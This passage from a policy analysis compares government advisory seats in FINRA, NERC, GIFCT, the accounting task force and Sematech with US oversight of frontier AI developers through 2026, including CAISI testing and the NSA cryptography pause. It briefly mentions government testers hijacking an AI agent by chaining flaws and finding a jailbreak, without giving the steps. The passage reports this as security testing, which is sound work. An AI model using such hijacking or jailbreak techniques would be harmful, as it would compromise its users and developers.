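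The second complaint is that FINRA has become an arm of the state. Frazier describes a gradual "federalization", in which the private body keeps doing the daily work while the government increasingly determines its rules and reviews its decisions. He thinks some of this was justified, because FINRA can fine people and drive firms out of business. But each new layer of approval and appeal reduces the speed and flexibility that made self-regulation attractive. The six years it took to tighten the expungement rules support his argument, although FINRA spent more than half of that time preparing and revising its proposals.

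The second complaint also has limits. FINRA chooses the subjects of most of its rules and writes the first drafts, and the SEC has to approve any rule that is consistent with the law. The change to the day-trading rule began with complaints from customers and firms, not with an order from the SEC. Brokers probably have the most influence over what FINRA proposes, and the SEC over what becomes a rule. If so, FINRA can be too close to the industry on matters the SEC doesn't examine closely and too close to the government on matters it does.

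An AI safety forum that only takes advice from the government is unlikely to become a branch of the government through its formal rules, because officials would have no veto over them. But if brokers could shape FINRA's agenda despite the SEC's veto, AI companies could shape a forum's agenda at least as easily without that check.

### The electricity regulator, which cannot rewrite a standard

A government can also have the power to approve or reject rules that it cannot write. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private nonprofit through which the electricity industry drafts and votes on reliability standards for the power grid. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve those standards before they become binding in the United States. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to propose one on a particular problem, but it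 cannot write or edit the text. It must also give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards it considered and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. FERC can also order NERC to propose a new standard, as it did after gunmen damaged transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013. The following March, it gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline. FERC approved the standard in November 2014 but objected to the word "widespread" in one requirement, because it might let owners leave out some important sites. The SEC could itself have started a proceeding to delete such a word from a FINRA rule, but FERC had to direct NERC to revise the standard. NERC submitted a version without the word in 2015.

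This arrangement suits an agency that can recognize a gap in a standard but knows less than the industry about how to fill it. Officials dealing with AI developers may well be in that position. The drawback is that the industry can send back another inadequate draft, and each round takes months. Even so, FERC could set a deadline that NERC had to meet. An agency with only advisory rights could have asked for the same standard, but the industry would have decided when to start work on it.

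## Other industry bodies in which officials advise

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is probably the existing body most like a forum of AI companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set it up in 2017 under pressure from the US and European governments, according to Israel Hayom (2024). They decided to turn it into an independent nonprofit after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the killings on Facebook. Only companies have votes on its board, and governments advise it through a committee that also includes civil society groups.

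Two older American bodies also let officials speak but gave them no vote or veto, though the government had more power to back its advice. A regulator attends meetings of the Emerging Issues Task Force, which interprets US accounting standards. Sematech, a research consortium of chipmakers, got about half its early budget from the Defense Department.

### GIFCT's advisory committee

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) announced the first members of its Independent Advisory Committee in June 2020 (GIFCT, 2020). The interim rules list Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States among the members, with Kenya still to be confirmed (GIFCT, 2021). The European Commission, a United Nations counterterrorism office and at least 12 civil society representatives also had seats. The committee could recommend priorities, but the rules did not require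 the company board to respond. The committee's chair sat on that board without a vote.

The companies later accepted a duty to respond to the committee's advice. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) describes them as free to ignore that advice if they tell the committee why. GIFCT's (2026) terms of reference, issued in January, require the board to give "a formal response and structured feedback" to every recommendation. Staff must also share relevant board papers before meetings, so the committee gets some of the information it needs to judge the reply.

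A single government has much less standing than GIFCT's advisory committee as a whole. Governments hold six to eight of the committee's 20 to 26 seats, and it decides by majority vote, so the other members can outvote all the governments before the companies receive any advice, though dissenters can record their views. An official who wants to raise committee business privately with GIFCT's director or the board's chair should do so in writing and copy the committee's chair. At ICANN, by contrast, governments have their own committee.

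### What the companies did with the advice

The board most clearly refused the committee's input when GIFCT hired a new executive director. The committee sent the board a formal request about the hiring and repeatedly asked to take part, but the board did not consult it during the selection, according to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023). The dispute led to more meetings, including regular talks between the committee's chair and the board's, but the committee had no say in the appointment. This is the committee's own account, though in the same report it admits that its advice was sometimes late.

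That report also found that GIFCT's staff answered recommendations quickly, but the committee often could not find out whether the board had accepted them or what it had done as a result. Some civil society members lost interest. The committee asked for written replies explaining which advice the board would use, how, and why it had rejected the rest.

GIFCT was more receptive to other advice from the committee. It carried out several of the committee's 2022 recommendations on its working groups and supported most of a plan for recruiting more companies. Its membership grew from 18 in August 2022 to 32 in 2024, but many of the new members were subsidiaries, and few ran the high-risk services the committee most wanted to recruit. Some of those services may have had no interest in joining.

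The committee also wanted a smaller platform on the board by mid-2024. The board revised its bylaws to make room, but then X, formerly Twitter, left, and only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube remained. About 18 months after the committee's deadline, GIFCT (2025) announced that Discord and Twitch had won seats for 2026. Neither is very small, and Amazon owns Twitch. The bylaws had already called for more members before the committee set its deadline, so it is hard to know how much the committee's advice contributed.

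The companies seem to have listened most to advice that helped with work they already wanted to do, and least to advice that touched on who controlled the organization. This is roughly what the models of advice without power would predict. An AI forum might likewise welcome an agency's help in designing a test but exclude the agency from a decision to admit or expel a developer.

### Government pressure on speech

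GIFCT's best-known tool is a shared database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and documents. When one company adds a fingerprint, the others can find copies on their own services and decide whether to remove them. A mistake, or an overly broad definition of terrorism, can therefore affect speech on many platforms.

In July 2020 Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups wrote to GIFCT's first executive director, objecting to a role for governments on its advisory committee. They argued that officials might use that role to get lawful speech taken down without going to court or passing a law. To users, the removals would look like a company enforcing its own rules.

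GIFCT's rules partly address this objection. Governments cannot hold a majority of the committee's seats, its chair cannot be an official, and every government on it must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect human rights online. But the number of seats is a poor measure of who does the work. The 2023 report found that governments contributed actively, while some civil society members, short of time and staff, were less engaged.

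In its 2024 report the committee suggested that GIFCT reconsider limiting the database to United Nations terrorist lists, and that it consult human rights groups as well as governments. There are good reasons to look beyond the UN lists, which leave out many violent far-right groups. But the proposal, which could expand a shared tool for finding and removing speech, came from an advisory body that included eight governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials or civil society members pushed for it, because committee members are not allowed to reveal who said what in meetings. An AI forum that wanted to reassure critics could publish each government's requests separately, at least when they concern what users may say or ask.

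### The committee in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Jonathan Russell of the Violence Prevention Network, who had once worked on Meta's safety policy team, became the committee's chair (GIFCT, 2025). By August 2026, GIFCT's *Governance* page listed six governments on the committee: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States and the United Kingdom were no longer on it. In January 2026, President Trump had ordered the US to withdraw from the Freedom Online Coalition, which would make the US ineligible for a seat under GIFCT's rules.

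Despite its absence from the committee, Britain worked with GIFCT in August 2026 on a report about file sharing, which appears on GIFCT's *News & Updates* page. A government with useful knowledge or money may be heard without a committee seat.

GIFCT is growing, and had 44 member companies by November 2026. GIFCT (2026) reports that the board wants to turn the committee into a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model", and that month GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council. The January rules may therefore have lasted less than a year. ICANN's board cannot rewrite its bylaws so easily, because the groups in the Empowered Community can reject changes. If an AI forum's board writes its adviser's rights into terms of reference that it can replace at will, it can also remove those rights at will.

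### The SEC's seat at the accounting task force

The SEC can write the accounting rules for companies that sell securities to the US public, but it has mostly left this to a private organization, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). In 1984 the FASB created the Emerging Issues Task Force to settle new accounting questions before companies adopted conflicting answers. At least seven of the 11 people the FASB chose for the task force in 2024 came from audit firms or companies that publish accounts, including Deloitte, KPMG and Citigroup, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force*. The others included investment analysts.

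The SEC's chief accountant attends the task force as an observer with the "privilege of the floor", and can join the discussion but not vote. This is a modest role, somewhere between observer and adviser. But in the task force's early years, the chief accountant told companies that SEC staff would challenge accounts that departed from any of its agreed answers. The SEC presumes that accounts are misleading if they do not follow accepted standards, and a company that loses such an argument may have to correct its accounts or delay a sale of shares.

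The members therefore had a strong reason to find out what the observer would accept before they voted, because an answer that SEC staff rejected would have been no use to the companies that relied on it. By about 1989 the task force had considered 200 issues, agreed on 131 and failed to agree on 25, according to a paper in the collection of the SEC Historical Society. Others went to the FASB, the SEC or another accounting committee, so the members knew that a question might go to the SEC if they deadlocked.

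For example, in October 1999, during the internet boom, chief accountant Lynn Turner sent the task force's chair a list of about 20 accounting problems at internet companies. A travel site that sold a $200 ticket and kept $20 might report the whole $200 as revenue. Websites also swapped advertising space without exchanging cash and reported the swaps as revenue. Investors often valued these companies by their revenue, so such choices could raise share prices.

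In January 2000 the task force decided that a company could book revenue from swapped advertising only if its own recent cash sales of similar advertising showed what the space was worth. Later that year it agreed on guidance for cases like the travel site's. Turner had no vote on either decision, but the SEC's staff had already published their own bulletin on revenue in December 1999, which covered when to report the full price and when only the commission. The task force might have reached the same answers alone, since auditors were worried too, but it decided on the swaps three months after the letter, which is fast for accounting.

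The observer can even use the meetings to announce a position without a vote. In July 2001 SEC staff told the task force how companies should classify shares that investors could make them buy back. In 2021 hundreds of special purpose acquisition companies, which raise money from the public to buy a private business, had to correct their accounts because they had counted some of these shares as permanent equity. The staff's position got its authority from an older SEC rule, and the task force only gave them a place to explain it.

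The task force has since lost some formal authority. The FASB already had to ratify its decisions, and a process introduced in 2024 made them only recommendations (Lugo, 2023, *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year to Leverage Emerging Issues*), so the chief accountant now advises a purely advisory group. This probably matters little to the SEC, whose staff can still challenge a company's accounts whichever private body wrote the standard. CAISI has no comparable power to reject a model after advising a forum.

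### Sematech and the Defense Department's money

Fourteen US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech in 1987 because Japanese companies were overtaking them in manufacturing. Until 1996, the federal government gave it about $100 million a year through the defense research agency DARPA. By law, public money could cover no more than half its costs.

Sematech's member companies ran the consortium and chose its research. The law required them to consult on each year's operating plan with the secretary of defense and an advisory council of officials and outside experts. Sematech also had to accept independent audits. Under these rules, officials could not order a particular project, but DARPA managed the grants and Congress decided every year whether to provide more money.

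In 1992, after environmental and labor groups campaigned against the toxic chemicals used in chip factories, Congress reserved $10 million of Sematech's next $100 million in federal funding for research on cleaner manufacturing methods. Sematech could receive that money only if it did the research. This condition was much stronger than advice, though it applied to only a tenth of the federal contribution.

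The member companies themselves made the biggest change to Sematech's research program. Sematech had planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes that all its members could use, but the members did not want to show one another their best methods, so it turned to helping the American firms that supplied their equipment (Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman, *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, 1994). Although the government paid half the budget, it could not make competitors share what they regarded as their main advantage. It might have the same trouble in an AI forum if the most useful safety information also revealed how a developer trained its models.

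Evaluations of Sematech were fairly positive about its work but less so about the need for a subsidy. The Government Accountability Office (then the General Accounting Office) concluded in 1992 that an industry-run consortium could improve an industry's technology while protecting the public's interest in how the money was spent. Sematech was only partly responsible for US chipmakers regaining ground from their Japanese rivals. Japan's economy was also slowing, a trade agreement had opened its market somewhat, and Intel was doing very well in microprocessors.

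In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other US chipmakers. They estimated that Sematech led members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total. One explanation is that the members stopped paying separately for the same work. If so, Sematech saved them money, and they had good reason to fund it without the government.

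In 1994 Sematech's board decided to stop seeking federal money after 1996, and the consortium continued on its members' fees. It had admitted only American companies while it received the subsidy, but by 1998 it was bringing in foreign ones such as Philips and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The federal government had funded Sematech to give American chipmakers an advantage over foreign ones, and it lost much of its influence over that aim when the funding ended. Public money could still influence Sematech's decisions, however. In 2007 New York State promised $300 million, and Sematech agreed to move its headquarters from Texas to Albany.

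### What gave the advice its weight

| Body | What officials could do | What could follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Advise through a mixed committee and get a reply | Nothing under GIFCT's rules |
| Emerging Issues Task Force | Speak but not vote | SEC staff could challenge companies' accounts or issue their own guidance |
| Sematech | Consult on the yearly plan | Congress could cut the money or attach conditions |

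The SEC's observer had the weakest written rights of the three but probably the most influence. GIFCT's committee has a right to a written reply. The SEC's observer did not need one, because companies would soon learn if the SEC disagreed with them.

Governments helped bring GIFCT about by demanding that companies act, much as in the model of self-regulation under threat. The European Union later passed a law that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. European officials can use that law to give orders directly to platforms, but it does not require GIFCT's board to follow the committee's advice on hiring or membership.

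Money gives officials less durable influence than regulatory power, and it is harder to use on a rich industry. DARPA's $100 million a year was large enough to matter to Sematech, while CAISI's entire budget is $10 million. A government could offer AI developers other things they want, such as classified intelligence about attackers or access to secure computers, and withdraw them if the companies ignored its advice. That would give officials some leverage, but they would find the threat awkward to carry out if withholding a warning left the public less safe.

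### How much three cases can support

These three bodies differ in more than the power behind the advice. Accounting questions have written standards and a regulator with decades of experience, chipmakers wanted help against foreign rivals, and GIFCT deals with speech, where many people want governments to have less influence. One case of each kind is not enough to separate the effect of regulatory power or money from these other differences. The three bodies are also well known and left good records. Unused advisory seats and forums that closed after a year would be harder to find, and including them might make the arrangement look worse.

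These cases show that an official can have some power without a vote, as the SEC's observer did. They also show that a duty to respond does not guarantee influence, since GIFCT's committee received replies and still could not tell what had happened to its advice. Estimating how often advisory seats work would require a much larger sample of industry bodies.

Changes within one organization are better evidence than comparisons between the three, because more circumstances stay the same. Sematech dropped its American-only membership within about two years of losing federal money, which suggests that the money helped keep the rule in place, although the chip industry was becoming more international anyway. GIFCT may soon offer a similar test. If its new council loses the right to a formal reply and the companies then adopt less of its advice, that would be some evidence that the right mattered.

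## How AI developers and governments have dealt with each other since 2023

Government pressure helped create the Frontier Model Forum, as it had helped create GIFCT. On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum five days later. They had presumably planned it already, but the commitment gave them a reason to go ahead. The US government has no seat on the Forum's board, but by December 2026 it had shut down one company's models for almost three weeks and had apparently persuaded three companies to stop a line of research.

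### The Forum and the advisory board it promised

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include companies somewhat behind the leaders. Membership is voluntary, and xAI has not joined, though it probably qualifies.

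When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, its founders said they would set up an advisory board within months. In 2024 the Forum still described a "global advisory board" that would inform its work and include leaders from academia and civil society. It now mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives when describing its governance. The Forum does not seem to have explained the change, so it may have dropped the plan or just stopped advertising it.

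Officials might not have sat on that board, since the 2024 description did not mention governments. But a mixed committee like GIFCT's would still have given outsiders a regular chance to ask why the Forum had chosen a particular standard. GIFCT's companies had an advisory committee for six years before replacing it, but the Forum's companies seem never to have appointed one, and no outside rule required them to.

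Governments are also not party to the March 2025 information-sharing agreement, which only member companies signed. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless describes its mandate as a trusted channel between industry, civil society and government. To learn what the companies have told one another, officials have to ask them.

Most of the visible advice has gone from the Forum to the government. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the Forum filed five public comments with US officials, on subjects including chemical and biological models and the security of AI agents. Anyone can compare these comments with what the officials later published. There is no comparable public record of what officials have told the Forum.

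### What American testers see

The closest thing US officials have to an advisory right is CAISI's agreements with individual developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added three more agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers covered to five.

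Government testers have unusually deep access. When a developer provides a version of a model with its safeguards removed, officials can measure what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards or stole the model. A test of the public version would mostly measure how often the model refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and cover models already on the market. Experts from other agencies can take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST. Developers can therefore hear from weapons and intelligence specialists they could not easily hire.

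It is less clear what a developer must do with CAISI's feedback. NIST's announcement only summarizes the agreements, but it mentions no duty to reply, so CAISI seems to be a very well-informed adviser that developers don't have to answer.

A case that OpenAI described in September 2025 suggests how such an adviser can still get results. CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought their other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

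The testers provided what Aghion and Tirole would call hard information, because the engineers could run the attack themselves and did not have to trust the testers' judgment. The fix was quick, and OpenAI had strong reasons to want a secure product. The case is much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond if CAISI advised it to hold back a finished model for six months because of a risk that nobody could demonstrate.

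### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has much the same role and about eight times the budget. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The institute had no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It does not certify models as safe, and it leaves release decisions to developers.

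The companies were slow to provide the access they had agreed to. In April 2024 Politico reported that Meta and OpenAI had not given the British institute access to their next models before release, while Google DeepMind had given it some. Access improved later that year. The British institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the findings. Neither country had passed a law requiring the companies to give access, so they may have cooperated because the testers had become more useful or because refusing had become embarrassing.

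Anthropic reported in September 2025 that government testers had found a jailbreak serious enough to make it restructure part of its safeguards rather than just block that one attack. The change was more demanding than OpenAI's one-day repair, and it is probably the best public example of a developer doing substantial work in response to official advice. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose which cases to describe, and a company has little reason to publicize advice it ignored.

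### The June order and the secret framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency, which handles US code-breaking and electronic surveillance, to design a framework for reviewing new AI models. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

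The White House decided to keep the framework secret. On September 9, 28 organizations asked the president to publish it, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

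Two events that summer gave developers reason to take the voluntary process seriously. The government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Businesses that had built products on those models lost a supplier without warning, and De Mooy found no published criteria for the decision or for restoring access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in a restricted release before it became more widely available. In an opinion piece critical of the process, De Mooy says the labs probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

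The shutdown was a use of decision rights, because an export order takes effect whether or not the company agrees. It also changes how a company interprets the next request. An official who asks for 30 days' access does not need to mention export controls if everyone present remembers them. DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulation under threat describes this mechanism.

In practice, the review may already work like a license. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not identify the models or the objections to them, so its claim is hard to assess. If it is right, officials have a power similar to the SEC's over FINRA's rules, but without the published reasons, deadlines and appeals that apply to the SEC.

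De Mooy would add some of those protections. She wants a time limit on each review, after which the company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power, much as a FINRA rule takes effect if the SEC misses its deadline. She also wants officials to give written reasons for each outcome and to let developers appeal. The company needs an explanation because the government's "advice" can keep its product off the market, whereas at ICANN it is the private board that has to explain itself to governments.

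Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed.

### The September commitment

The voluntary accord of September 29, 2026, asked much less of the companies. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four points, under which each company should have:

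1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
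4. An independent committee of the company's own board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of the four points gives officials a role. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves.

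The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump explained that the companies would be "policing each other" because they had so much to lose if something went wrong. But the four points do not let any company inspect another's controls, and competitors are unlikely to volunteer that access, even though one company's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them.

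The second point also depends on managers listening to their own staff. The commitment followed a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over that breach. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the breach. Managers might also have ignored an internal team with the same standing as those employees.

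If the companies are to police one another, the Forum would be the natural place to do it, but its membership does not match the list of signatories. The CAISI agreements cover a third set of companies:

| Company | Forum member | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | September commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
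| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | None announced | No |
| Nvidia | No | None announced | Yes |

Only three of the eight companies are in all three arrangements. An official with a seat at the Forum would meet Meta, whose models CAISI may not see before release, but not xAI, whose unreleased models CAISI can test.

### What followed the commitment

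The most visible follow-up was the government's "Super Intelligence Force", a federal AI task force that Trump announced on October 4. Director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It had adopted its charter by October 15 (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

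According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began with the charter, they end in mid-February 2027. The request goes further than the September commitment, under which companies report incidents only to their own boards. It is advice, but it sounds like an order. The commitment contains no penalty for a lab that doesn't report, but a lab might be reluctant to refuse a task force run by the head of US intelligence and a regulator that enforces competition law.

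Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies are keeping their promises, because the four points do not require companies to publish anything. The public might not know, for example, whether a company hired an excellent auditor in October or none at all.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, provided the companies work with the government and others.

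### The request to pause cryptography research

The most striking case of influence became public in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government in private talks, which VandeHei dates to the summer. VandeHei also says Google was making similar progress, to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

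The NSA then asked the labs to pause this work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites sources who say that Anthropic has held back such work since October, that Google nearly stopped its own in November, and that OpenAI paused too. VandeHei is less sure that every lab complied. Both reports rely on people who spoke privately, so the request is better established than the extent of the pause.

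On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move to newer encryption methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by the discoveries. Three days later, the labs responded to the growing publicity in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They also promised to move their own systems to the newer methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

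In their statement, the labs defended the research without announcing or denying a pause. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not keep adversaries from finding the same things. The labs seem to have accepted the request but disagreed with part of the reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

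The NSA has also shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a serious obstacle for labs that employ foreign experts, some of whom could lose access to their own work.

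The pause also has a drawback for security. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research anyway. The argument for the pause is that a lab's findings are themselves worth stealing, and US intelligence officials feared that China might steal them. Both arguments could be right, since a pause reduces the risk of theft but gives rivals time to catch up.

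The companies had several reasons to comply. They shared the government's interest in keeping encryption intact, the NSA knew more about code-breaking than they did, and the NSA was part of a government that had recently switched off one company's models. In formal models, shared interests, knowledge and power are separate reasons to follow an adviser. All three were present here, so it is unclear from this case which mattered most.

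Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries promptly, and within months they faced a pause and draft restrictions. That could affect what companies report next time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a company with good information is more willing to share it with officials who cannot overrule the company. Another lab might now wait until it is sure that a finding matters. A compulsory first look for the NSA would in theory address that reluctance, but the agency would still depend on the lab to recognize a significant finding and hand it over.

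### Influence without a seat

US officials can influence AI developers without a seat in an industry body, but most of the evidence concerns one company's model or one kind of research. To set standards, a forum needs several competitors to agree on questions such as how much testing is enough, and the public record contains very little about whether officials have shaped such an agreement. One of the few leads is the government's feedback on Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, but the content of that feedback remains private.

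This secrecy is the biggest difference from ICANN, where anyone can read the governments' advice and the board's reasons for rejecting it. In the cryptography case, the public learned of the NSA's request from anonymous sources about two months after Anthropic had reportedly stopped work. Some of that delay was justified, because hostile governments would have learned from an announcement in October that common encryption had a weakness worth looking for, before the NSA had guidance ready for the people who relied on it.

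That reason does not apply to everything the government withholds. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Without revealing weaknesses in any model, these figures would let Congress and smaller developers see whether 30-day reviews usually finish on time and whether officials treat some companies more leniently than others.

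The known cases are a poor guide to how often developers follow advice, because only a handful of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations have a reasonably full public account of the developer's response. Developers may have acted on nearly all the findings or only on the easy ones, and the public record would look much the same in either case.

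## How advisers and forums can be captured

Suppose an official tells an AI forum that new models need 60 days of safety testing, then says six months later that 30 are enough. The companies may have shown her good evidence that a second month of testing finds nothing more, or she may be hoping for a job with one of them. An outsider who sees only her two recommendations can't tell which explanation is right.

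### A test that separates capture from influence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the word "capture" for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. A statement of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
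2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that aimed at the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

In the testing example, the public interest might be in finding dangerous abilities before release. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that 30 days of testing misses dangers that 60 would catch, and that the companies set out to change the official's mind. If 30 days are enough, there was no capture, however hard the companies lobbied her.

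Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict standard will miss some real cases. They think false alarms are the bigger problem, because people often infer capture solely because an industry benefits from a rule. The best-documented American case they know of is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the airline business, and they doubt that anyone has proved even in that case that the airlines caused the board's decisions.

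They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains something from regulation, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. For an adviser, strong capture would mean the public would be better off with her seat empty. That could easily happen if her presence reassured people about a standard that did not protect them.

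The statement of the public interest is the hardest part to adapt to an AI forum. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the laws that Congress has passed. A voluntary forum has no such law, so its charter would have to say what the official is there to protect. If the charter said only that she should "promote safe innovation", almost any advice would fit, and nobody could show that her advice had shifted.

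### What policy experts reported in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies were influencing US policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the US testing institute had signed its first agreements with developers. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

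Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which industries influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts separately. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
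| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules or none, and were much less concerned that large companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

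The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing people a list also prompts them to mention what is on it. The study is nearly three years old, and officials and developers dealt with each other far less then. It is still useful for deciding which channels to examine.

### Information, jobs and a shared outlook

Companies can steer an adviser by choosing what she sees. A forum might send her a summary of its test results that leaves out the runs that went badly, and her advice would then be wrong even if she gave it honestly. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave examples of this kind of selection, such as OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues more broadly that technology companies restrict access to the data policymakers need.

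Meeting with industry does not guarantee answers either. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports that industry representatives came to a meeting of one European expert group, listened to the discussion and would not answer questions.

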